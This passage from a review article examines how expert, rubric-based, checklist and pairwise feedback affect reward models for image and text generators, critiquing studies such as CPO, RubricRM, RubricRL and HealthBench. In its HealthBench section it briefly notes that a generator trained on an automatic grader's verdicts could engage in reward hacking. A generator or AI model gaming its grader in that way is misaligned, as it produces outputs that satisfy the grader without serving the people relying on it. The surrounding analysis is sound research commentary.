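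### The results and the ablation

Meng and colleagues tuned two generators, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and the newer FLUX. The labelling agent then counted faults in 300 images from each model.

| Model | Faults per image | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 5.84 | 0.2646 | 0.518 |
| SDXL, Diffusion-DPO | 5.79 | 0.2906 | 0.919 |
| SDXL, NPO | 5.21 | 0.2786 | 0.873 |
| SDXL, CPO without stabilisation | 5.21 | 0.2918 | 0.926 |
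| SDXL, CPO | 5.18 | 0.3039 | 0.931 |
| FLUX | 5.12 | 0.2853 | 0.870 |
| FLUX, Diffusion-DPO | 4.40 | 0.3210 | 1.152 |
| FLUX, CPO | 3.78 | 0.3212 | 1.153 |

CPO produced fewer faults than Diffusion-DPO on both generators, but NPO (negative preference optimization) did almost as well as CPO on SDXL. NPO trains an extra model on ordinary preference pairs with the winner and loser swapped, then uses it to steer the generator away from what people dislike. On SDXL, pairwise preferences were apparently enough to remove nearly as many faults as detailed labels did.

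The ablation tests more directly whether the detail in the labels matters. Meng and colleagues trained SDXL with CPO's full signal and with two coarser ones. The scalar signal averages the seven root dimensions into one score, and the binary signal reduces each dimension to a win or a loss. FID measures how far generated images as a group are from real ones, and lower is better.

| Signal | Faults per image | FID | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
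|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SDXL) | 5.84 | 89.48 | 0.1963 | 0.2646 | 0.518 |
| Scalar | 5.84 | 91.99 | 0.1959 | 0.2649 | 0.519 |
| Binary | 5.27 | 87.43 | 0.2080 | 0.2921 | 0.930 |
| Full | 5.18 | 87.37 | 0.2083 | 0.3039 | 0.931 |

Meng and colleagues conclude that performance rises with the granularity of the feedback. However, the model trained on scalar feedback had the same number of faults as the untrained one and nearly the same scores on everything else except FID, which got worse. Scalar rewards have improved many other generators, so the training here probably failed to use the score. Meng and colleagues don't explain how they turned one number into the two noise targets that CPO needs.

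The binary signal still has a separate label for each of the seven dimensions, so it isn't an ordinary pairwise preference. Comparing it with the full signal shows how much finer labels add when the dimensions are already judged separately. The finer labels removed 0.09 faults per image, less than 2%. If fault counts vary about as much as counts of random events with the same average, the standard error of a difference between two sets of 300 images is about 0.19, or about twice the gain.

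Only HPSv2 improved noticeably, from 0.2921 to 0.3039, and that may be chance too. When Meng and colleagues varied the guidance strength, HPSv2 was 0.2837 at 1.5, 0.3039 at the default of 2, and 0.2865 at 2.5. Over the same settings, PickScore fell from 0.2172 to 0.2083, then rose to 0.2171. Guidance strength would likely affect the scores more smoothly, so these jumps probably reflect variation between runs or evaluations. Meng and colleagues report one result per setting and don't state whether they repeated any run.

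Guidance strength also affected the faults more than label detail did. Raising guidance strength from 1 to 3 reduced the faults from 5.26 to 4.87, about four times as much as switching from binary to full labels did.

Varying the amount of training data gives somewhat better evidence that the labels are useful. The generator made 5.77 faults per image when trained on 10% of the labelled paintings, 5.53 when trained on half, and 5.18 when trained on all of them. But the larger sets also contained more paintings, which might have improved the generator even without useful labels. Training on the same paintings with shuffled labels would have separated the two effects.

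The comparison with Diffusion-DPO is also uncertain because Meng and colleagues, who follow its training configuration on SDXL, don't state which preference data their DPO baselines used. If those baselines were trained on general images such as Pick-a-Pic's, CPO had the advantage of training on paintings before being tested on painting prompts.

None of these experiments tests the effect of the tree structure. The merits and faults appear in the training prompts as words, without their level or branch, so a flat list of the same leaves would give the same training data.

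### Fault counts and the user study

The same agent labelled the training paintings and counted the faults in the generated ones. If it mistakes a harmless feature for a fault, CPO could teach the generator to avoid that feature, which would lower the fault count without improving the images.

Ten people checked the agent's labels on 100 paintings and found that 88.7% of the labelled attributes were present. Accuracy ranged from 82.0% for shape and form to 96.2% for colour. The check covered merits and faults together and didn't measure how many attributes the agent missed.

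Some of Meng and colleagues' illustrations raise doubts about the fault count. They show the original painting for three prompts beside the generated versions. For an olive grove in the manner of Van Gogh, the agent counted 21 faults in the original, 3 in SDXL's image and none in the image by CPO combined with NPO. For a bridge at dusk in the manner of Monet, the counts were 10, 6 and 1. Three examples are too few to establish a pattern, but the agent may be counting visible brushwork as a fault, or counting more faults in complicated pictures.

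The user study is stronger evidence because people judged the images. Ten participants with training in art or design compared pairs of images for 150 prompts and chose the better image on each of the seven root dimensions. They preferred FLUX trained with CPO to FLUX trained with Diffusion-DPO in 84.1% of choices. For SDXL, where both versions also used NPO, they preferred the CPO version in 63.5%.

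HPSv2 and ImageReward rated the two versions of FLUX almost equally, but the participants evidently saw a difference. This supports the idea that expert criteria capture something these reward models miss. However, the participants didn't judge the models from the ablation, so their preference could come from the paintings used in training, the new loss or the detailed labels. They answered with one pairwise choice for each dimension, so simple choices can show differences in expert qualities when the question names the quality.

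### Rubrics for individual prompts

A *rubric* is a list of criteria, often weighted, that a judge uses to grade an output item by item. When a rubric is written for a single prompt, every item applies and can be very specific, such as "the man has left the bank" for the river prompt. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks that have no answer a program can verify.

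Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricRM*, present a reward model that writes its own rubric. It receives a prompt and two images, chooses three to five criteria, gives them weights that add up to 1, and describes what each score from 0 to 4 means. It then scores both images on every criterion. The total for image $k$ is

$$S(I_k)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,s_i^k,$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$ and $s_i^k$ the image's score on it. The model prefers the image with the higher total.

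In one of Kan and colleagues' examples, the prompt is for an image of geese flying in a V over a flooded cranberry bog. The model weighted content and realism at 30% each, and composition and logical consistency at 20% each. One image scored 4 on every criterion, for a total of 4.00. The other scored 2, 1, 1 and 0, for a total of 1.10. The model listed the same fault, unnatural stripes across the bog, under content, composition and consistency, so it lowered three scores even though the instructions require each criterion to cover a separate aspect.

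The humans whose judgements went into RubricRM didn't write any rubrics. Kan and colleagues started with 31,835 preference pairs for image generation and 30,695 for editing. They showed each pair to a "teacher" model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, together with the human choice, and had it write a rubric and scores to match. They discarded any example in which the weighted totals contradicted the choice. RubricRM first learned to imitate these examples, then practised scoring with GRPO while the teacher's rubric stayed fixed. Its reward for the practice was

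$$R=\sum_i w_i\,b_i\,\phi_i,\qquad b_i = 1-\frac{|\Delta_i^{pred}-\Delta_i^{ref}|}{8}.$$

$\Delta_i^{ref}$ is the difference between the teacher's scores for the two images, and $\Delta_i^{pred}$ is the difference between RubricRM's scores for them. The factor $\phi_i$ is 1 if the teacher and RubricRM score the same image higher, 0.6 if only one of them gives a tie, and 0.1 if they score different images higher. For example, if the teacher scores the images 4 and 0 and RubricRM scores them 1 and 0, $b_i$ is $1-3/8=0.625$ and $\phi_i$ is 1.

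The teacher's reasons may not be the annotators'. The teacher knew which image had won and had to explain why, much like the people in choice-blindness experiments. Kan and colleagues had three AI models write rubrics for the same 400 choices, and on average the models' criteria overlapped by only about half. Kan and colleagues argue that different valid criteria can support the same preference. That is reasonable, but it also means we can't tell from a rubric which criteria the annotator used.

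The rubrics still made the reward model more accurate. Kan and colleagues trained two versions each of a 4-billion-parameter and a 9-billion-parameter model on the same pairs, without the GRPO stage. One version predicted only the human choice, and the other wrote the rubric and scores before predicting it. The table gives their accuracy on human preference tests.

| Test | 4B, choice only | 4B, rubric | 9B, choice only | 9B, rubric |
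|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMRB2, generation | 65.1% | 70.1% | 66.4% | 70.3% |
| GenAI-Bench | 68.7% | 72.0% | 71.1% | 73.0% |
| GenAI-Bench, verified | 77.8% | 82.9% | 80.9% | 83.2% |
| MMRB2, editing | 69.2% | 71.5% | 69.2% | 73.8% |
| EditReward-ERB | 39.4% | 43.6% | 40.8% | 45.0% |
| EditScore-ERB | 85.4% | 83.3% | 83.9% | 85.1% |

The rubric version did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Because the human labels were the same, the improvement must have come from what the teacher added or from how the model used it. A rubric makes the model write out its reasoning before it answers, and also passes on some of what the teacher, a much larger model, detects in the images. Training on the teacher's free-form explanations, without criteria or weights, would have shown whether the rubric itself was necessary. Kan and colleagues also didn't train an image generator with RubricRM.

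### Training image generators with checklists

Feng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RubricRL*, did train generators with rubrics. OpenAI's o4-mini writes ten yes/no criteria for each prompt, covering such things as the number of objects, colours, positions, lettering and aesthetics. The same model then checks each generated image, and the reward is the share of criteria that the image meets. An image that meets eight of them gets 0.8. Feng and colleagues compared this with other rewards under the same training set-up and reported these GenEval scores:

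| Reward used in training | Qwen-Image | FLUX |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.841 | 0.812 |
| HPSv2 | 0.794 | 0.802 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.817 | 0.828 |
| CLIPScore | 0.852 | 0.852 |
| X-Omni (several rewards, fixed weights) | 0.854 | 0.833 |
| RubricRL | 0.909 | 0.897 |

GenEval favours the checklist because the two test much the same things. On DPG-Bench, which uses longer prompts, RubricRL's lead over the next-best reward was only 0.3 points for Qwen-Image and about 1 point for FLUX. Participants in a user study also picked RubricRL's images most often, which is evidence that the improvement wasn't limited to automatic tests.

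The experiment can't show that separate criteria caused the improvement, because o4-mini is a far more capable judge than most of the reward models in the comparison. Feng and colleagues' main results don't include a generator trained on a single overall grade from o4-mini. Ten annotators who checked 1,000 criteria agreed with o4-mini's verdict in 94.8% of cases, so o4-mini may have been a good judge even without a checklist.

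The judge, o4-mini, was less reliable on poor images. When Feng and colleagues trained a small generator based on Qwen2.5-0.5B, its GenEval score for counting fell from 0.250 to 0.247. They attribute this to o4-mini miscounting overlapping or merged objects, an error that splitting the judgement into simple questions does not prevent.

### An overall grade with the rubric in view

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had AI models write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or science question, usually from a reference answer. Each criterion was essential, important, optional or a "pitfall", meaning a common mistake to avoid. GPT-4o-mini then graded a small language model's answers during GRPO training.

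Gunjal and colleagues used the rubrics in two ways. In explicit aggregation, the judge decides whether the answer $\hat y$ to prompt $x$ meets each criterion ($c_j=1$) or not ($c_j=0$), and a program computes the weighted share:

$$r(x,\hat y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,\hat y)}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

The weights were 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one overall grade from 1 to 10.

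Having the judge give a single grade for the whole answer worked best overall. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that fixed weights are hard to tune, as one of their examples shows. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood. The rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, and their weights add up to 5.3. An answer that recommends the wrong dose but meets every other criterion gets $4.3/5.3$, or 0.81. A brief answer that gives the right dose but omits the optional point and two important ones gets $3.6/5.3$, or 0.68. A judge giving a single grade can treat the wrong dose as disqualifying.

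However, the judge performed much worse without a rubric. The table gives scores on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a test of medical answers, after training on a separate set of HealthBench prompts.

| Basis for the judge's overall grade | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The answer alone | 23.9% |
| A comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
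| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric written without a reference answer improved the score by 8.1 points. Writing down the criteria first apparently helped the judge, GPT-4o-mini, apply what it already knew. The gain doesn't seem to come from a more knowledgeable author, since rubrics that GPT-4o-mini wrote itself led to a score of 32.7%.

The size of the gain may depend on the test, because HealthBench also grades answers with physician-written rubrics. When Gunjal and colleagues trained on their own medical questions with four judges, the advantage of rubrics over plain grades ranged from 0.1 to 4.7 points. The benefit isn't limited to tests that use rubrics, since rubrics also helped on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, with a relative gain of up to 7% over plain overall grades.

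Criteria tailored to each question worked better than the same four general criteria, including correctness and conciseness, applied to every answer. This fits Meng and colleagues' claim that the relevant criteria change from case to case. But the tailored criteria also contained facts from the reference answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring.

The importance labels and pitfalls added nothing measurable. The score was 37.2% with the complete rubric, 38.8% without the importance labels and 37.2% without the pitfalls. An apparently identical run with the complete rubric gave 35.9%, so differences of a point or two may be noise. Gunjal and colleagues suspect the pitfalls didn't help because AI models are poor at anticipating another model's mistakes. CPO's fault labels, in contrast, describe faults the agent has found in a particular painting.

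### Grading criteria separately or together

A judge can also read the whole rubric at once and still give a separate verdict on each criterion. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tests this, but its main method is to grade one criterion at a time to avoid the halo effect. Gunjal and colleagues' results don't conflict with this precaution. Their weighted sum may have done worse because of its fixed weights, even if the separate verdicts were accurate.

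Evidence from essay marking is mixed. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports the closest agreement between language models and human markers on a dataset with one overall score per essay, and weaker agreement on a dataset with six separate scores per essay. The datasets contain different essays, so the difference may have little to do with the grading method.

Separate verdicts are useful even if they don't produce a better total, because they show where a judge or a generator fails. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a judge that identified 70% of the answers in a test set that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long. A single overall grade would have hidden this difference from developers. *Autorubric* also used the pass rate on each criterion to revise the instructions of an AI agent that writes peer reviews, and raised the agent's score from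 0.47 to 0.85.

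## Expert judges and disagreement between judges

Painting experts helped to write the criteria in Meng and colleagues' tree, but an AI agent applied them. The choice of judge is separate from the feedback format, since a pathologist can answer a plain yes or no, and a person without medical training can fill in a long form that a pathologist designed. Studies of expert feedback often change both at once, so it is hard to tell whether the expertise or the detail improved the result.

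Experts may notice faults that other people miss, or they may notice the same things and value them differently. A simple feedback format can still capture both kinds of knowledge if the reward model has enough judgements to learn from.

### A pathologist's yes or no

Sun, Butte and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Synthetic Medical Images with Clinical Knowledge using Human Feedback*, tested a very simple feedback format on images of bone marrow cells. They trained a diffusion model on 2,048 real images, 128 for each of 16 cell types, to make small pictures of any of these types on request. Many of its pictures looked convincing but were biologically wrong, for example because a nucleus had the wrong shape for its cell type.

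An expert pathologist checked 3,936 generated images against seven criteria, including cell size, the shape of the nucleus and the colour of the material around it. To save time, the pathologist recorded only whether each image violated any criterion. A reward model learned to predict this verdict. The reward model also trained on real images with randomly assigned cell types, which counted as implausible if the type was wrong.

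The researchers tuned the generator with a weighted version of its original training. If $r(x,c)$ is the predicted plausibility of image $x$ for cell type $c$, the loss is

$$L = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\big[r(x,c)\log p_\theta(x\mid c)\big] - \beta_r\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\big[\log p_\theta(x\mid c)\big].$$

An image with a predicted plausibility of 0.9 therefore counts nine times as much as one with 0.1. The second term keeps the generator close to the real images.

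An expert then judged 400 images from each version of the generator and found 21% plausible before tuning and 75% after. But during feedback collection, the pathologist had accepted 38% of the untuned generator's images, and the drop from 38% to 21% is far too large to be chance. Either the pathologist had become stricter or a different expert applied a different standard.

Sun and colleagues ran a second test that didn't depend on anyone's opinion of the generated images. They trained programs to identify cell types from different sets of images, then tested the programs on real cells. F1 measures accuracy and penalises both missed and false identifications.

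| Images used to train the classifier | F1 |
|---|---|
| Generated, no feedback | 60.3 |
| Generated, automatic feedback | 63.5 |
| Generated, pathologist's feedback | 75.8 |
| Real | 79.0 |

The automatic feedback came from a classifier that checked whether an image matched its cell type. The pathologist evidently knew things this classifier didn't, and one yes or no per image was enough to convey much of that knowledge. Even a tenth of the verdicts had a noticeable effect. Because the pathologist didn't record the seven criteria separately, the study can't show how much doing so would have added.

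### Medical checklists without an expert at every image

More recent medical studies have experts write the criteria and leave the judging to AI models. In *Doctor Approved* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a dermatologist designed checklists for 20 skin conditions, each with five criteria: the lesions' location, type, shape/size, colour and texture. GPT-4o checked pairs of generated images against the checklists, and the researchers used 1,024 of these pairs to tune Stable Diffusion with DPO. Medical experts later judged 200 images per method and found that 55.5% of the tuned model's images met at least three criteria, compared with 18.5% for a similar generator without the feedback.

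This study also varied how detailed the expert's instructions were while keeping the same AI judge. A classifier trained partly on images generated without any feedback identified 31.5% of real cases correctly. Feedback based on a checklist with one sentence per condition raised this to 32.8%, and a five-part checklist raised it to 38.3%. The added detail helped a good deal, perhaps because GPT-4o lacked the dermatology knowledge to fill in what the short checklist left out. A second classifier showed a similar advantage for the longer checklist, but its four results for the short one are identical to those the paper reports for another training method, so one set is probably a copying error.

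In *CRAFT* (2026), Chung, El Darzi and colleagues went further and had AI models write the checklists too. Their reward combines four measures, one of which uses a medical model related to CLIP to score how closely an image matches the checklist. Physicians rated the resulting chest X-rays higher in a blinded comparison, which is the best evidence for the method. The checklist score is doubtful, because CRAFT's skin images scored higher (0.158) than real photographs (0.135), so a higher score can't simply mean greater medical accuracy. In surgery, *Towards Application Aligned Synthetic Surgical Image Synthesis* (2025) replaces human labels with a score for how well each image serves a later task.

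### Trained writers and general readers

None of these medical studies had laypeople judge the same images as the experts, but research on writing has compared the two groups. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 readers trained in creative writing programmes and 516 college-educated general readers to choose between short passages in the style of a well-known author. A trained writer had written one passage and an AI model the other, and the readers didn't know which was which. The models either worked from instructions and examples or had been trained on the author's complete works.

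| | Prompted, quality | Prompted, style | Trained on author, quality | Trained on author, style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert readers choosing AI | 27% | 29% | 58% | 74% |
| General readers choosing AI | 57% | 51% | 70% | 80% |
| Agreement among experts (kappa) | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Agreement among general readers (kappa) | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.26 |

The percentages for prompted models are converted from the paper's odds ratios. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the experts' preference for human writing as six- to eightfold. Their ratio divides the odds that the AI passage wins by the odds that the human passage wins, which gives the square of the ordinary odds. So an eightfold preference means the experts chose the human passage a little under three times as often as the AI one.

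When the models were only prompted, experts and general readers preferred opposite passages on quality. Both groups chose between two texts, so this simple format can record expert judgement if experts make the choices. A reward model trained on the general readers' choices would have learned to favour the writing that experts rejected.

The experts preferred the models' passages once the models had trained on an author's books, so they weren't simply loyal to human authors. Before that training, they tended to reject passages that an AI detector rated as machine-written, and clichés accounted for about 16% of this effect. General readers didn't penalise such passages. One weakness is that the experts had also written the human passages. They never judged their own, but they may have shared their colleagues' taste.

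Low agreement among general readers could mean that they guessed or that their tastes differed. Guessing alone wouldn't explain why they favoured AI passages overall. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025), which studied conflicting evaluations of AI stories, grouped readers by the features they valued. One of the main groups, mostly lay readers, favoured rich but accessible language. Experts and other readers therefore seem to disagree partly because their tastes differ.

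### A reward model from writers' edits

Experts can also contribute training data by correcting model output. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) used 1,282 AI-written paragraphs that professional writers had edited, with about eight edits to each. Each paragraph also had a quality score from 1 to 10 before and after editing. The researchers could therefore train reward models on the same expert work either as preference pairs, in which the edited version wins, or as separate scores.

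Whether pairs or scores worked better depended on the underlying model. With ModernBERT, a small network for reading text, the reward model predicted 67.7% of judgements in a collection of five test sets when trained on pairs, 73.4% when trained on scores and 74.3% when trained on both. With the much larger Llama 3.1, the figures were 57.6% for pairs, 47.9% for scores and 60.6% for both.

The best reward model agreed with experts on between 67% and 99.8% of pairs in the four expert test sets. On the fifth, where ordinary users of a chatbot site had chosen between responses, it was right 51% of the time, no better than guessing. The 99.8% is less impressive than it looks, because a program that only detects AI writing scored 100% on the same test. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that the crowd's judgements are broader and noisier. But GPT-4o predicted 55% of the crowd's choices and only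 38% of the experts' choices on the edited paragraphs, which suggests that the two groups also want different things.

To test the reward model in use, the researchers had language models write 100 drafts and 20 edited versions of each. For each draft, three of nine professional writers ranked the draft, a random edit and the edit with the highest reward. The average ranks were 1.58 for the edit with the highest reward, 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the draft. Selection by the reward model helped more than editing did, even though the random edit came only from versions that the model had scored at least as high as the draft. An individual writer preferred the text with the higher reward only 55% of the time when the rewards differed by half a point or less, but 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points.

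### Experts who judge images

There is much less evidence directly comparing art-trained and lay judges of generated images. *ArtiMuse* (2025) has professional experts write comments on eight aesthetic attributes of each image and give an overall score. This records expert opinion in detail, but expert opinion alone can't show what a layperson would have missed.

*Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) comes closer to testing a layperson with a detailed form. One annotator had run workshops where community members helped decide what makes an image of their artifacts appropriate. A second annotator, who had not met the participants, applied the same rubric to the same 50 images per artifact. The second annotator sometimes departed from a criterion's intended meaning, because the first was also relying on memories of how participants had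 reasoned. A form can therefore convey some of an expert's knowledge, but applying it as intended can still require knowledge that it leaves out.

Professional training doesn't make people agree about design, as the low agreement in the designer-feedback study suggested. In *DesignPref* (2025), trained designers each compared 600 pairs of app screens. Two designers chose the same screen 62.4% of the time. Chance would give 50%, so their agreement beyond chance is

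$$\frac{0.624-0.5}{1-0.5} = 0.248.$$

This value is Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa. When the designers also had to say whether their preference was strong or slight, alpha fell to 0.104. One designer gave extreme answers 0.17% of the time and another 94% of the time. Experts can thus agree less when they give richer feedback than when they make a plain choice.

*TASTE* (2026) finds that designers ranking graphic designs agree about as much as users do about films, and less than crowdworkers ranking images for photographic quality. The designers' rankings still differ clearly from random ones on every criterion. For interfaces, *AUV-Bench* (2026) reports agreement (alpha) between 0.33 for colour and 0.43 for layout. Trained readers in the writing study agreed more than most of these judges, so the effect of expertise on agreement depends on the domain, and perhaps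 on how similar the experts' training was.

### HealthBench and its physicians

OpenAI's HealthBench uses detailed rubrics written by physicians. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), each rubric item has a criterion, a point value from −10 to +10, and a verdict of met or not met. An answer that earns 10 points for advising an emergency visit and loses 6 for naming the wrong drug would total 4 on these two items.

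*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts from 186 of HealthBench's 262 physicians on 34 criteria that physicians had agreed to use across many conversations. In most cases, two physicians judged the same answer on the same criterion, and the verdicts differed in 22.5% of cases. Since 77% of all verdicts were "met", random verdicts at that rate would differ about 35% of the time, so chance-corrected agreement is roughly 0.36.

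The automatic grader, GPT-4.1, agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other. Its macro F1, which gives "met" and "not met" equal weight, was 0.709 against the physicians, who scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against each other, depending on the theme. This makes the grader a reasonable substitute for one more physician, but it doesn't rule out reward hacking if a generator is trained on the grader's verdicts.

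Differences in strictness between physicians explain little of the disagreement. The identity of the physician accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and the criterion for 15.8%. The other 81.8% includes both noise in how physicians judge particular cases and real differences between answers, since some answers meet a criterion that others fail, and physicians often agree on which. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute all of it to noise, but based on the rate at which pairs of physicians disagreed, noise makes up closer to 60% of the total variation.

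Their most useful finding is that physicians disagreed more often when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous (28.0% of cases) than when there was no such uncertainty (13.2%). When the conversation was clear but medical knowledge itself was uncertain, the rate was 13.4%. Physicians apparently disagree more when each has to guess at the missing facts. The effect is reliable but small, and accounts for about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

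### Error, taste and purpose

Two annotators can disagree about image B because of error, taste or purpose, and each calls for a different remedy. In the case of error, one annotator may have overlooked the malformed hand, and would change the verdict if someone pointed it out. If they differ in taste, both may have seen the hand, but one likes the light so much that the hand doesn't matter. If they differ in purpose, one may want a picture for an anatomy class and the other for a poster about river swimming, and they might agree completely if they were choosing for the same use.

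Researchers can correct annotators' errors when the answers can be checked. *TangPoetryBench* (2026), a test of images made from classical Chinese poems, asked annotators to flag pictures that contained the poem's own text. The researchers then checked every image and found that the annotators had caught only 21 of 41 such pictures and had wrongly flagged 12 others. Averaging these errors with correct answers would preserve nothing of value, so the researchers settled on one answer per image. Agreement was lowest on overall and emotional judgements, which can't be checked this way.

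Some errors occur because annotators contradict their own earlier judgments. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who saw the same borderline biopsies twice agreed with themselves only 53% of the time, which suggests that relying on a single expert is risky. Measuring this inconsistency requires annotators to judge some outputs again. *XPASS-Vis* (2026), which collected data on artworks, fashion images and videos, showed each annotator 12 items of each kind twice. If people repeat their own ratings but differ from each other, the disagreement is more likely due to taste than carelessness.

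The annotation format can also create disagreement. In *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), annotators rated the realism of images from 1 to 5, and for 62.2% of images the highest and lowest ratings differed by more than a set threshold. When annotators instead painted over the flawed regions, agreement (alpha) reached 0.82, with a wide interval from 0.56 to 0.89. However, the researchers calculated agreement from the share of the image each person painted, so two people who marked equally large areas in different places would count as agreeing.

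Differences of purpose are the easiest to prevent, because the annotator or user can state the purpose. If nobody does, a reward model averages over it along with the rest of the hidden context. Some of the designers' apparent differences in taste may be differences of purpose, since each designer could have imagined different users for the same screen.

### What averages and votes discard

If three of five annotators choose image A and two choose image B, a majority vote records a win for image A, as if all five had chosen it. Majority voting can therefore make judges look more united than they are. In one experiment, individual expert readers preferred the quality of human writing to that of prompted AI writing about 73% of the time. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), which appears to analyse the same experiment, reports 82.7% after majority voting.

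A *soft label* keeps the split. If a share $q$ of annotators chose image A, and $d$ is the reward of image A minus that of image B, the loss is

$$L(d) = -q\log\sigma(d) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-d).$$

The loss is lowest when the predicted chance $\sigma(d)$ equals $q$. For a three-to-two split, $q$ is 0.6 and the best difference in reward is about 0.41. With the majority label, $q$ becomes 1 and the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so training treats a contested choice as a certain one. Keeping every vote is enough to avoid this, because training on all five choices as separate examples gives the same average loss as using a $q$ of 0.6.

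*TASTE* argues that the low agreement between designers calls for soft labels or a separate fit for each criterion. The argument is sound but incomplete, because a soft label doesn't show who disagreed. If half the annotators always prefer the brighter picture and half the darker one, the soft label $q$ is 0.5 for every pair, the same as if nobody cared about brightness.

Averaged scores have a similar problem. A picture that two people both rate 3 has the same average as one they rate 1 and 5, though the second picture would delight one user and disappoint another. Averaging reduces random error. If a single designer's ratings have a reliability of 0.40, a standard formula gives the average of three designers' ratings a reliability of $3\times0.40/(1+2\times0.40)$, or 0.67. *AUV-Bench* also finds averages more reliable than single ratings. But when judges differ in taste, a reliable average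 may describe a preference that none of them holds.

### Tuning for one person

A separate reward for each person keeps this information. *Personalize at Test Time* scores every image on a set of dimensions $s_k$ that all users share, and learns only the weights $w_{u,k}$ for user $u$:

$$r_u(x) = \sum_k w_{u,k}\,s_k(x).$$

It finds the weights that best explain the user's past choices under the Bradley–Terry model. In the river example, image A had marks of 2 for match and 5 for plausibility, and image B had 5 and 3. For a user whose weights are 1 for match and 0.5 for plausibility, image A scores 4.5 and image B scores 6.5. For another user with the weights reversed, the scores are 6 and 5.5, so that user prefers image A. If the two users' weights were averaged, image B would score higher for both.

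The learned rewards predicted about 77% of choices that weren't used to fit them. They guide the generator while it makes an image, without changing its parameters. Each user needs only a short list of weights, so the method can work with few choices, but it can't represent a taste for something that the shared dimensions don't measure.

Dang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Preference Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models*, tuned the generator itself. A vision-language model converts a few of a user's past choices into a list of numbers that represents the user's taste. The generator, Stable Cascade, receives this list through extra layers alongside the prompt, so one generator can serve many users, including new ones. It can also move gradually between different rewards. Training uses a version of the Diffusion-DPO loss and Pick-a-Pic's user identifiers. *Sell It Before You Make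 It* (2025) uses a related design for online shopping, drawing the user's taste from customer profiles.

Given four example choices from a new user, Dang and colleagues' generator beat the original Stable Cascade in 76% of comparisons. This is weaker evidence for personalisation than it seems, because GPT-4o judged the images instead of the users themselves. The figure also includes any improvement from preference tuning that would have helped every user. To isolate the effect of personalisation, users could choose between images the generator made with their own example choices and images it made with someone else's.

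Four choices between two images carry at most four bits of information, enough to distinguish 16 kinds of taste. Tuning the generator to a new user must therefore rely mostly on data from other people who chose similarly. Personal tuning also treats every choice as a matter of taste, so a user who picks an image without noticing its malformed hand may get more malformed hands.

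## Whether richer feedback beats simple feedback at equal cost

A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between more judgements and more detailed ones. In Wu and colleagues' study, interface designers who spent the same time on each feedback format made nearly six times as many choices between two screens as they did annotated sketches. Richer feedback is worth collecting only if the detail makes up for judging fewer outputs. Most experiments on richer formats don't hold the cost constant.

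### What a fair test needs

In a fair test, the same annotators judge the same outputs in every format. Otherwise a difference between formats could come from stricter judges or easier images. Task order also matters. Zhao and colleagues' experts rated all the Chinese paintings first and compared them after a two-day break, so familiarity may have helped the comparisons. The designers did their four tasks in random order, which spreads any such advantage evenly across the tasks.

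The comparison has to hold time or money equal, not the number of labels. Some richer formats take little extra time. Marking passages added about 9% to the time for choosing between two long responses, and stating a willingness to pay added 6–10%. The reward model's design also affects how many judgements it must make later, when it is in use. Bai and colleagues point out that a reward model that judges images in pairs needs $G(G-1)/2$ judgements to compare a group of $G$ images fully. For 16 images, that is 120 judgements, or 240 if the model checks both orders. A model that scores one image at a time needs 16. They therefore use human choices to train their reward model but have it score images individually.

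Each feedback format also needs a training method that can use it. In CPO's ablation, training on scalar scores left the generator almost unchanged, probably because the method couldn't use them. A reward model may also have less information than the annotators did. Jin and colleagues note that their annotators could compare images for the same prompt, whereas the reward model receives one image at a time.

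Lastly, the evaluation should not favour either format, and this is the hardest condition to meet.

### Circular evaluation

A simple vote can miss what the richer format recorded, while a test based on the richer criteria favours the generator trained on them. Suppose one generator learns from pairwise choices and another from marked regions of images, and the second makes fewer malformed hands. Judges who glance at two pictures and pick the better one may not notice the hands, in which case the test will show no difference. If they count malformed hands instead, the second generator will win, but the count ignores anything the first does better, such as lighting.

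In Bansal and colleagues' chatbot experiment, for example, each kind of training data did better when the evaluation used its own format. The pattern persisted when the researchers converted the ratings into choices before training, so the training loss alone doesn't explain it. It also appeared when the judge was GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had supplied the training labels.

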